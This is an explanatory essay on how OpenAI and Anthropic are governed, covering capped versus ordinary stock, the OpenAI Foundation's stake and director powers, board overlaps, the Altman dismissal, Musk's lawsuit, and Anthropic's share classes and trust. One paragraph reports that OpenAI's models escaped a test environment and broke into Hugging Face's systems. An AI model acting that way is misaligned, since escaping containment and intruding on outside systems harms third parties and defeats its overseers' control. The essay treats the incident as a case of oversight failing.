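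Issuing claims to staff and new investors also affects what the nonprofit receives. Under the old terms, each new capped claim increased C. If OpenAI had raised $40 billion with a fivefold cap, it would have added $200 billion to the claims ahead of the nonprofit's. Now that OpenAI issues stock, new shares reduce s instead, so issuing enough to give new holders a tenth of the total would cut the nonprofit's stake from 26% to 23.4%.

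The formula also treats V as fixed, although a company that can raise more money might become larger. If a company with $100 billion of capped claims distributed $200 billion, the nonprofit would receive the remaining $100 billion. A 26% stake would pay the nonprofit as much only if the company distributed about $385 billion.

### Appetite for risk

A cap makes an investor's position more like a lender's. Suppose a company can choose between two plans that both distribute $130 billion on average. The steady plan always distributes $130 billion. The risky plan has a 10% chance of distributing $1,300 billion and otherwise distributes nothing. Capped claims total $100 billion, as before.

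| Average payout | Steady plan | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Investors and staff, capped | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Nonprofit, under the cap | $30 billion | $120 billion |
| Investors and staff, with 74% of the stock | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| Nonprofit, with 26% of the stock | $34 billion | $34 billion |

With ordinary stock, owners who care only about their average payout have no reason to prefer either plan. Under the cap, if the company gambles, investors' expected payout falls by nine tenths while the nonprofit's quadruples.

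One reason to cap investors' returns at a company whose product might be dangerous is that investors who can earn nothing above the cap have no financial reason to accept extra danger for a larger profit. In a 2020 remark quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, Altman also said that a successful OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that it would not be acceptable for one group of investors to have that.

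But the cap only transfers the financial motive to gamble from investors to the nonprofit, which at OpenAI also controlled the company. The design therefore depended on directors who cared more about the nonprofit's mission than about its income.

A cap's effect on incentives also depends on how close an investor is to reaching it. A first-round investor with a 100-fold limit whose stake has grown fivefold has nearly the same incentives as an ordinary shareholder. An investor close to the limit would rather collect the return than take further risks, and an employee whose equity is close to the limit might leave for a rival whose stock can still rise.

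Capped investors can also try to negotiate the cap away. They gain most from this when the company looks likely to exceed the cap, which is also when the nonprofit's claim is becoming valuable. Microsoft was well placed to bargain because OpenAI could not change its structure without Microsoft's consent. Under the 2019 agreement, major decisions needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed most of the money, and GeekWire reports that Microsoft's first investment alone made up 85% of the total.

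### Why OpenAI moved to ordinary stock

OpenAI dropped the cap mainly to raise more money. In December 2024 it wrote that investors at the scale it now required "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Altman told reporters in May 2025 that more capital would also make it easier to buy other companies, and that the new form would be easier to understand, as Fortune (2025) reported. When a company buys another with stock, the sellers need to be able to value that stock, which is hard if it has its own cap and its own place in the order of payment.

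Altman also argued that the market had changed. In his letter that month, quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, he wrote that the capped structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of intellectual work. With several strong companies competing, a profit far above the caps is less likely, and investors who dislike one company's cap can buy shares in another.

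By then OpenAI had promised investors that it would change its structure. A financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of 2025, according to GeekWire. Obsolete reports that investors in the two latest funding rounds could reclaim $26.6 billion plus interest if OpenAI did not shed its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines.

OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. According to its *Our structure*, all the owners now hold the same kind of stock, with no cap on its gains. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Its stake and warrant were together worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion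 for the warrant, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

Microsoft's 49% share of profits became 27% of the stock, partly because the profit share ended at the cap, while stock doesn't expire. On the unadjusted figures, Microsoft receives more from the stock once lifetime distributions pass about $341 billion. If they reach $1 trillion, it receives $270 billion instead of the capped $92 billion. Nadella acknowledged in court that Microsoft now holds more of the business than the nonprofit does, and said this was because Microsoft had taken a risk.

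Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that after the exchange the nonprofit had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". This is a real advantage, because under the old terms the nonprofit might have waited decades for its residual claim to pay anything, and it would have received very little if OpenAI had turned out to be only moderately profitable.

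### How much did the nonprofit give up?

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, estimates that the conversion took more than $250 billion from the nonprofit, and perhaps more than $500 billion. He argues that most of the money OpenAI might make lies in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion, and that the old terms gave the nonprofit nearly all profits above that level. He quotes the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which recalls OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saying that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would go back to the world.

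If the caps had stayed fixed, the nonprofit would receive less under the new terms at either of two levels of total distributions, $1 trillion and $500 billion. If OpenAI eventually distributed $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $731 billion under the old terms, while a 26% stake would bring it $260 billion, or $471 billion less. At $500 billion, it would receive about $101 billion less.

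Mowshowitz's calculation uses the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the caps totaled about $272 billion. That is close to the figure from the trial, but it leaves out the 20% increases. After ten increases with nothing paid out, investors and staff would have had a claim to the whole $1 trillion, and the nonprofit would have received more from stock. At $10 trillion, the critics are right even after ten increases, because the nonprofit would have received about $8.3 trillion under the cap and would get $2.6 trillion from its shares. Their case therefore depends on OpenAI either paying out early or becoming larger than any company has ever been.

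Nobody knows how likely that is. Mowshowitz quotes a calculation by the journalist Garrison Lovely that puts OpenAI's value at $30.9 trillion, using the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions about AGI, but calls it "deeply silly". During the negotiations, Morgan Stanley, which advised Microsoft, valued OpenAI at between $122 billion and $177 billion, and Goldman Sachs, which advised OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. The final terms implied a value of $500 billion. At the lowest of these values, the nonprofit's residual claim was unlikely to pay out, but it could still be worth a lot. A 1% chance of receiving $30 trillion has an expected value of $300 billion, before discounting for the wait.

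The $500 billion valuation does limit how much the nonprofit could have lost. It covered everyone's claims on OpenAI, including the nonprofit's, so at that valuation the nonprofit's old rights were worth at most $500 billion. The nonprofit received stock worth $130 billion in return, so it lost at most $370 billion, and it would have lost that much only if everyone else's claims were worthless. A larger loss would mean that investors were paying far too little for OpenAI.

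The argument about fundraising is harder to settle. Mowshowitz accepts that new investors might have insisted on uncapped shares, but OpenAI could have sold them those and left the old caps in place. Microsoft had already invested its $13 billion, so OpenAI did not need to raise Microsoft's cap to get that money. He also doubts that investors who bought in when the company was valued at less than $200 billion would have asked for refunds when it was worth $500 billion.

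One of his readers replied that nearly all the money OpenAI had raised since late 2023 came on the condition that it would become a normal company, and that otherwise OpenAI would be worth less than the 26% stake. This is plausible for a company that was spending far more than it earned, but the change would have to increase distributions substantially. If OpenAI would have distributed $500 billion under fixed caps, it would have to distribute about $889 billion under ordinary stock before the nonprofit received more than it would have under the caps.

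Microsoft's veto may explain the outcome better than new investors' needs do. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent, and Microsoft also gave things up in the deal, including its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud contracts. This explains why Microsoft got something, but it doesn't show that it should have come at the nonprofit's expense. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a legal study of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, concludes that all three end up resolving such conflicts in favour of financial interests.

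OpenAI's board approved the terms unanimously, with advice from independent financial advisers, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the conversion proceed. Musk's lawsuit did not undo the conversion. In May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims.

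## What does a nonprofit gain by controlling OpenAI?

The OpenAI Foundation received ordinary shares and a warrant when it gave up its claim to everything above the cap, and it kept the right to choose OpenAI's directors. The shares could pay for more grants than almost any charity has ever made. The right to choose directors could matter more, because it lets the Foundation stop OpenAI from doing something profitable but dangerous. But to do that, the Foundation's directors would have to act against a company whose shares make up nearly all of the Foundation's wealth.

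### The shares and the warrant

The Foundation's stake has probably shrunk since October 2025, when it was 26%. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* puts the company's value in June 2026 at $852 billion. If the $122 billion that OpenAI had raised earlier in the year all went to buy new shares at that valuation, the new investors own about 14%. The Foundation would then own about 22% and Microsoft about 23%, or slightly less after stock grants to staff. Even so, the Foundation's stake would be worth about $190 billion, up from $130 billion for the original 26%.

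The warrant pays only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. OpenAI says the number of extra shares depends on how far the price exceeds that threshold. For example, if a share cost $100 at the start and the warrant covered 10 shares at a set price of $1,000, it would pay nothing unless the share price rose above $1,000. Any gain above that price would be paid in shares.

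| Share price after 15 years | Gain on the warrant | Extra shares for the Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| $900 | $0 | 0 |
| $1,100 | $1,000 | 0.9 |
| $2,000 | $10,000 | 5 |
| $4,000 | $30,000 | 7.5 |

The test uses the share price, which rises more slowly than the company's value when the company sells new shares. OpenAI's value rose 70% between October 2025 and June 2026, from $500 billion to $852 billion. But $122 billion of the later figure was new investors' money, so on the same assumptions the share price rose only about 46%. The warrant also pays nothing if the share price passes the threshold in year eight but falls back below it by year fifteen.

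Ordinary shares account for $140.2 billion of the $167 billion total in the Foundation's tax filing for 2025. The rest is the value of the warrant, which is very uncertain because it depends on guesses about OpenAI's share price in 2040. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the Foundation now has more net assets than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation. The OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

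### What the Foundation can do on paper

The Foundation's power over OpenAI comes from a separate share class called Class N. A memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI describes these shares. While the Foundation holds them, it alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove those directors. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or issue more Class N shares. The Foundation could therefore sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. Only the Foundation's own directors can decide to give up the Class N shares.

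The Foundation's right to remove directors is weaker than its right to appoint them. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's original plan to convert, points out that the Foundation shares the right of removal with others. Holders of Class B shares seem to have some vote on directors, because the memorandum exempts some issuances of Class B shares from a general rule against creating such votes. If those holders can dismiss a director but cannot choose the replacement, they could remove someone who had delayed a profitable product, but the Foundation could then appoint someone equally strict.

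Two state attorneys general had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because they supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". OpenAI first proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control, and in October 2025 they agreed, with conditions, not to object to the new plan.

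| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | A limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | OpenAI has not publicly defined "safety and security" |
| Safety and Security Committee | This Foundation committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it | Its members are part-time and depend on the company for information |
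| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two Foundation directors would have no seat on the company's board | All the others can sit on both |
| Staff and technology | The company must supply what the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge | The Foundation has to ask for it |
| A change of control, of mission or of Class N rights | The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting | Notice is not a veto |

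The first condition gives the mission much more weight than it would have at an ordinary public benefit corporation. Suppose OpenAI could earn $5 billion by releasing a model now instead of waiting three months to do more safety testing. The directors must ignore the $5 billion if they treat this as a safety decision but can count it if they call it a product decision, so much depends on who classifies the decision.

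The notice period gives California time to object, but the attorney general would probably have to go to court to block a change. The memorandum lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it.

### Nine directors on both boards

In October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI said the overlap was meant to avoid "fragmented governance". Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined both boards in July 2026.

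The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano as a second separate director in September, meeting OpenAI's deadline. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has since worked on AI safety for the US government. He joined the safety committee and can observe the company's board meetings but not vote. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

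That makes eleven Foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. A majority is six, so to restrain the company, Kolter and Christiano would need votes from four directors who also sit on its board. Directors who serve on both boards know what the company is doing, while a separate charity board that met a few times a year might know very little. But a director who has already approved a decision for the company is poorly placed to judge it again for the Foundation.

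Some directors also have other business with OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site, describes a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and Cerebras, a chip maker in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. None of this proves that anyone acted improperly, but an independent director is more useful if they can oppose the chief executive without risking their own interests.

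Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter provided some evidence in May 2026, when he testified that his committee had formally asked OpenAI to delay two models and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said the company had not resisted. These delays show that the committee uses its power, but their length and cost are unknown, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI gave up much.

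That July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part in the attack. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had on 27 June linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier escapes. It also found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee oversee the company.

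The power to halt a release would not have prevented this attack, because the models had not yet been released. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, but it can act only on problems it learns about in time. It could learn about them much sooner if it had a few technical staff of its own and direct access to incident reports. Under the memorandum, the Foundation already has the right to ask the company for both.

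OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, appears to see the Foundation's job more narrowly. He testified that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit has used its full power over OpenAI's management once, and lost. On 17 November 2023, its board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the board's six members made the decision; the other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had agreed to invest $13 billion, learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

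Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft then offered to hire him, Altman and any employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Many of them also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead on those terms if the company collapsed.

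The board agreed to take Altman back after five days. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, three of the four directors who had dismissed him, left the board. Sutskever had changed his mind and signed the employees' letter. D'Angelo, the fourth, stayed, and Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events for the new board, which announced in March 2024 that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

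Nobody seriously disputed the directors' legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff work for the replacement they chose. Microsoft could credibly offer to hire the staff because it had money, computers and broad rights to use OpenAI's technology, so they could have continued similar work there. If they had left, the nonprofit would still have controlled OpenAI's office, contracts and models, but it would have had nobody to improve the models.

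The directors could still have refused to reinstate Altman and let the staff leave. Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. But if the board had acted on that view, much of OpenAI's research would probably have continued at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no control.

The board handled the episode badly, which makes it weaker evidence against nonprofit control in general. The board gave employees no concrete example of what Altman had done and had no permanent successor ready. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from it. The staff might have reacted differently if they had heard this on the first day, although the pending share sale would still have given them a reason to want him back.

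Another such crisis would now cost the nonprofit more. If it halved OpenAI's share price, the Foundation's stake would lose about $95 billion in value. Microsoft could also still offer staff an alternative. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030, or until AGI arrives if that is sooner. Delaying one model is a much smaller step than dismissing the chief executive and gives staff less reason to leave, so the safety committee's powers are probably easier to use than the right to remove directors.

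### *Musk v. Altman*

A court can also hold a nonprofit to its purpose, if someone with the right to sue does so in time. Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. In August 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in federal court, arguing that they had accepted gifts for a charity and then used it to build a business that made them and their investors rich. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. The main claims at trial were breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else.

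In January 2026 Musk asked for between $79 billion and $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft. He later said that any money should go to the nonprofit, and he also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the conversion. With a 22% stake in the company, the Foundation would have gained about $78 from every $100 the company paid it, because its shares would have lost about $22 in value.

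OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain only a nonprofit, and that Musk himself had supported a for-profit arm when he expected to control it. It also said he was trying to hurt a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

The jury that sided with OpenAI in May 2026 decided only that Musk had sued too late. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to donors. On appeal, Musk would have to overturn the finding on timing before any court could consider that question.

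Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem here because OpenAI changed in stages between 2019 and 2025. A donor who tolerates the first change, hoping that the nonprofit will stay in charge, may find that the deadline to sue has passed by the last one. State attorneys general are better placed to object because supervising charities is their job. They negotiated with OpenAI and accepted a structure that many of its critics still consider unfair to the nonprofit.

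### Grants, and when to sell

The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. That is 0.02% of what it owned at the end of the year, but it held ordinary shares only for the last two months. When it received them, Taylor announced that it would commit $25 billion, with no deadline, to curing diseases and making society resilient to AI. In March 2026 the Foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year, according to Fortune (2026). 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026) reports that by December the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million.

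At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would take 25 years to spend. American private foundations must generally distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on assets of $167 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so this rule does not apply to it. Not For Private Gain calls the pace surprising because Altman expected to have AGI inside the company by the end of 2026. If he is right, money spent preparing for AGI would do the most good now.

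The Foundation has reasons to give its money away slowly. It hired its first full-time staff only in March 2026, and people who must give away billions in a hurry are likely to waste some of it. Waiting has also paid well so far, if OpenAI's share price rose 46% between October 2025 and June 2026. But keeping so much of its wealth in one company's stock is risky. If OpenAI's shares fell by 80%, a holding of $190 billion would become $38 billion.

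OpenAI is losing money, so the Foundation cannot expect to fund itself from dividends. To make large grants, it has to sell shares, borrow against them or find another donor. Suppose it holds a 22% stake worth $190 billion and sells 5% of its shares each year while the price rises 10% a year.

| | First year | Tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised for grants | $9.5 billion | $14.1 billion |
| Stake left at the end of the year | 20.9% | 13.2% |

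Over the ten years, the nonprofit would raise about $117 billion and still own shares worth $295 billion. Issuing new shares to staff and investors would shrink its percentage stake further. If this diluted existing shareholders by 3% a year, the nonprofit's stake would end just below 10%.

The Foundation would keep its Class N shares, and with them its right to appoint directors. It could still lose influence, because ordinary shares may carry votes on mergers or on removing directors, and other investors may take less notice of a charity that has little money in the company. The Foundation would also have less reason to care whether the company does well.

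For a charity whose main duty is safety, a smaller financial stake may be an advantage. With 22% of the shares, the Foundation loses $2.2 billion if it delays a model and OpenAI's value falls by $10 billion, which is more than two years of grants at the present pace. If it had sold half its shares and invested the money broadly, the same delay would cost it about $1.1 billion. A large shareholding pays for more grants, but it also gives the people who oversee safety a financial reason to avoid delays. Selling gradually would weaken that reason and reduce the risk of losing everything in a crash.

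A stock market listing would make the Foundation's shares much easier to sell, because they would have a daily price and many buyers. OpenAI says it has confidentially filed for a public offering but has not decided when to hold it (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Dina reported that it might come in 2027. The new shares would dilute the Foundation's stake again. If the company sold new shares equal to 5% of the enlarged total, the Foundation's 22% would become about 21%. Investors might also press for changes to Class N before buying. The Foundation would have to consent to any such change, and California would get its 21 days' notice.

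What the Foundation pays for matters as much as how much it spends. In June 2026 it became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing company money. If OpenAI's company would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's gift mostly saved money for the other shareholders, who own 78% of OpenAI. OpenAI's proposal that AI companies give the federal government 5% of their shares raises a similar question, because OpenAI has not said whether the shares it gives would come from the Foundation.

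### Older companies that foundations own

Charitable foundations have controlled large companies for over a century, mostly in northern Europe. In Denmark they control the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Founders often set up these foundations to keep a company independent after they die and to spend part of its profits on science or culture.

Studies had found foundation-owned companies about as profitable as investor-owned ones, although economists expected them to do badly because nobody who controls a foundation gets rich when its company earns more. Hansmann and the economist Steen Thomsen tried to explain this in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), using data on 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They measured how far each foundation stood apart from its company's management, including how separate the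 two boards were. Companies performed better when the distance was greater. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that distance makes a foundation's board judge the company's managers as an outside owner would.

The Danish result links independent foundation boards to higher profit, which suggests that OpenAI's overlapping boards may hurt its returns. But OpenAI's critics worry about whether the Foundation will put its mission ahead of profit, and a foundation focused on returns might raise them and do nothing for safety. The result is also a correlation. Well-run companies may be more willing to accept an independent foundation board, so their profits may come from good management that was already in place.

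*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Thomsen and three colleagues, compares Danish foundation-owned companies with others. The foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Their founders wanted this, although keeping managers longer is good only if they manage well.

Both studies have a selection problem, because a founder usually leaves a company to a foundation after the company has succeeded. If 10 of 100 new companies last thirty years, and the founders of 5 of those 10 then create foundations, the 5 will look durable beside the original 100, although foundation ownership had nothing to do with their first thirty years. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing companies of similar age, size and industry, but they cannot see everything that led one founder to create a foundation and another to sell. OpenAI is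 also an unusual case, since it loses billions of dollars a quarter and depends on outside investors, while the typical Danish company grew from its own profits.

Novo Nordisk's division of rights is the closest match to OpenAI's. Its foundation owns about 28% of the shares but has about 77% of the votes, through a share class with extra votes. In 2025, after Novo had lost ground in the market for obesity drugs and its share price had fallen by more than half, the foundation demanded a faster change of directors than the board wanted. The chair and six other directors left. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former Novo chief executive, also became chair of the company's board.

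No revolt like the one at OpenAI followed. A foundation can therefore replace the leadership of a huge company without having to reverse the decision, at least when it is trying to rescue the business. The other shareholders also wanted Novo to recover. The nonprofit's control of OpenAI would face a harder test if it made a decision that left shareholders poorer. Novo also pays large dividends, so its foundation can fund grants every year without selling its controlling shares.

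American examples are rarer. Since 1969, tax law has generally stopped a private foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20% of a company's voting stock. One exception is the trust that supports the Milton Hershey School, a Pennsylvania school for poor children. In 2002 the trust had just under a third of the shares in the chocolate maker Hershey and about three quarters of the votes. Its trustees decided to sell so that the school would depend less on one company. Local people feared for their jobs, and the trustees abandoned the sale after the state's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop it.

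In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), the legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff compared Hershey's share price with the price they would have expected from wider market movements. The shares gained over 25% on news of the possible sale and lost nearly 12% when the trustees dropped it. Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, including roughly $850 million that belonged to the trust.

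They read the gap as a sign that the trust had been controlling Hershey badly. Some of the gap may instead reflect what a rival such as Wrigley, which bid for Hershey, would have paid to combine the two businesses and cut costs. Shareholders would have gained from those cuts, but the town would have borne some of the losses, which the share price doesn't measure.

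## How does Anthropic separate votes from profits?

The Hershey trust and the OpenAI Foundation own shares in the companies they control, so they can lose money by restraining those companies. Anthropic tried to avoid this conflict by letting trustees with no financial stake choose most of its directors. When it sold shares to the public in November 2026, it also gave its founders a majority in nearly all other votes, however few shares they keep.

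### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, three of which have votes but no claim on profits. The "general vote" in the table covers matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of any directors the trust does not choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
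| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires one |
| F (one share) | A company formed by seven founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

In the sale Anthropic closed on November 20, the public bought 1.127 billion Class A shares, while Google and six other business partners bought Class N shares privately. According to Zinner, citing the final prospectus, Amazon then owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, before some extra shares in the public sale diluted both stakes slightly.

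Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which give them no say in general votes. If every share had one vote, they would together have almost three times as many votes as the founders. A Class N share normally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. The buyer can then vote, but the Class A holders still share the same 49.9% of the votes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the founders' 50.1% also stays the same if Anthropic issues more Class A shares.

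### A tenth of the profits and most of the votes

The seven founders together own about 1.68 billion Class A shares, which is roughly 10% of the company and worth about $139 billion at the offering price. If Anthropic distributed $100 to its shareholders, the founders would get $10, Amazon and Google together would get $28, and the other shareholders would get $62.

In a general vote, the founders can add the votes from their Class A shares to the 50.1% from Class F. At least a third of Anthropic's shares are Class N, counting those held by Amazon, Google, the November buyers and Anthropic's own charitable fund. That leaves at most about 11.2 billion Class A shares. The founders own about 15% of them, which brings their total to around 58% of the vote.

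| | Share of profits | Share of the general vote (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | 10% | 58% |
| Amazon | 14.6% | 0% |
| Google | 13.4% | 0% |
| Buyers in the public offering | 6.6% | 5% |
| Everyone else | 55% | 37% |

The gap will widen if the founders keep their promise to give away 80% of their shares. They would then own about 2% of the company but still have the Class F share. Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away as much as 98% and keep a say in the Class F vote. If all seven did that, they would control the general vote with about 0.2% of the profits. The founders may also keep the votes on some of the shares they give away. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies among the contracts filed with the S-1 that let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote shares belonging to charities.

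As with the OpenAI Foundation, the founders would lose less money by putting safety first if they held a smaller stake. If a delay for more testing cut Anthropic's value by $50 billion, they would lose $5 billion with 10% of the shares and $1 billion with 2%. But they would also lose less by using their control for private benefit. In the earlier example, a controller with 10% of the equity would give up a project with a $3 million private benefit only for one worth at least 27% more. With 2%, the other project would have to be worth almost two and a half times as much. The founders may also care how much their gifts are worth to the charities that receive them, which would make the size of their own stake matter less.

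### When the founders disagree

The Class F share belongs to a limited liability company whose seven members include Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. A majority of the members decides how to vote the share, so any four of them can control a general vote, as *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while 60% of the Class A votes are in favour. The Class F votes then also divide 60 to 40, and the proposal gets 60% overall. When the founders are deadlocked, the Class A shareholders therefore decide the outcome, including the founders, who still vote their own Class A shares.

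Class F ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained members for 90 days. Until then, if four founders left, two of the remaining three could decide the vote. After Class F ends, the Class A holders would control the general vote, while the trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

### Who chooses the seven directors

Anthropic says the trust elects a majority of its board, but this is true only under a certain condition. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the board seats fall into three groups.

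| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust alone |
| Three | The general vote, which the founders control |
| One | The trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent |

The trust also needs the committee's consent to remove the seventh director, and the founders will probably control the committee. If Anthropic's management wants to release a model that the trustees think is dangerous, the trustees can replace their three directors with people who will vote against the release. But if the three directors chosen by the founders vote for it, the seventh director decides, and the trustees cannot remove that person alone.

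The founders can't be sure of winning either, because they need the vote of at least one director the trust nominated. An independent-minded seventh director could therefore be a strong check on both sides. But the need for consent makes it likely that the founders will find the seventh director acceptable.

An empty board seat can also shift power. Before the public offering, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post by loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could usually break a tie. By leaving the seat empty, at least from May to October, the trustees gave up their majority for that time.

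Even if a majority of the board were united, it would have to intervene for the trust to affect a particular product. Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had found no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring management to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. Directors can normally overrule or replace a chief executive, but they have to know about the problem before the release.

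The trustees can ask Anthropic for information. Morley and colleagues describe this as a broad right, although Anthropic may withhold material to protect confidential customer information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The trust also gets advance notice of some major actions. One example, given by loops, is the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Notice gives the trustees time to lobby directors or replace some of them before the action takes effect, but not the power to veto it.

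### How trustees get their seats

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic went public. The trustees elect new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Anthropic says they own none of its shares, receive none of its profits and are paid only for their time and service.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Only Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The original group included Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz thinks the trust now looks like a body for good governance rather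 than for AI safety. Experience running institutions may be what the trustees need if they mostly choose directors, but it would be less useful if they had to judge for themselves whether Anthropic's safety tests were adequate.

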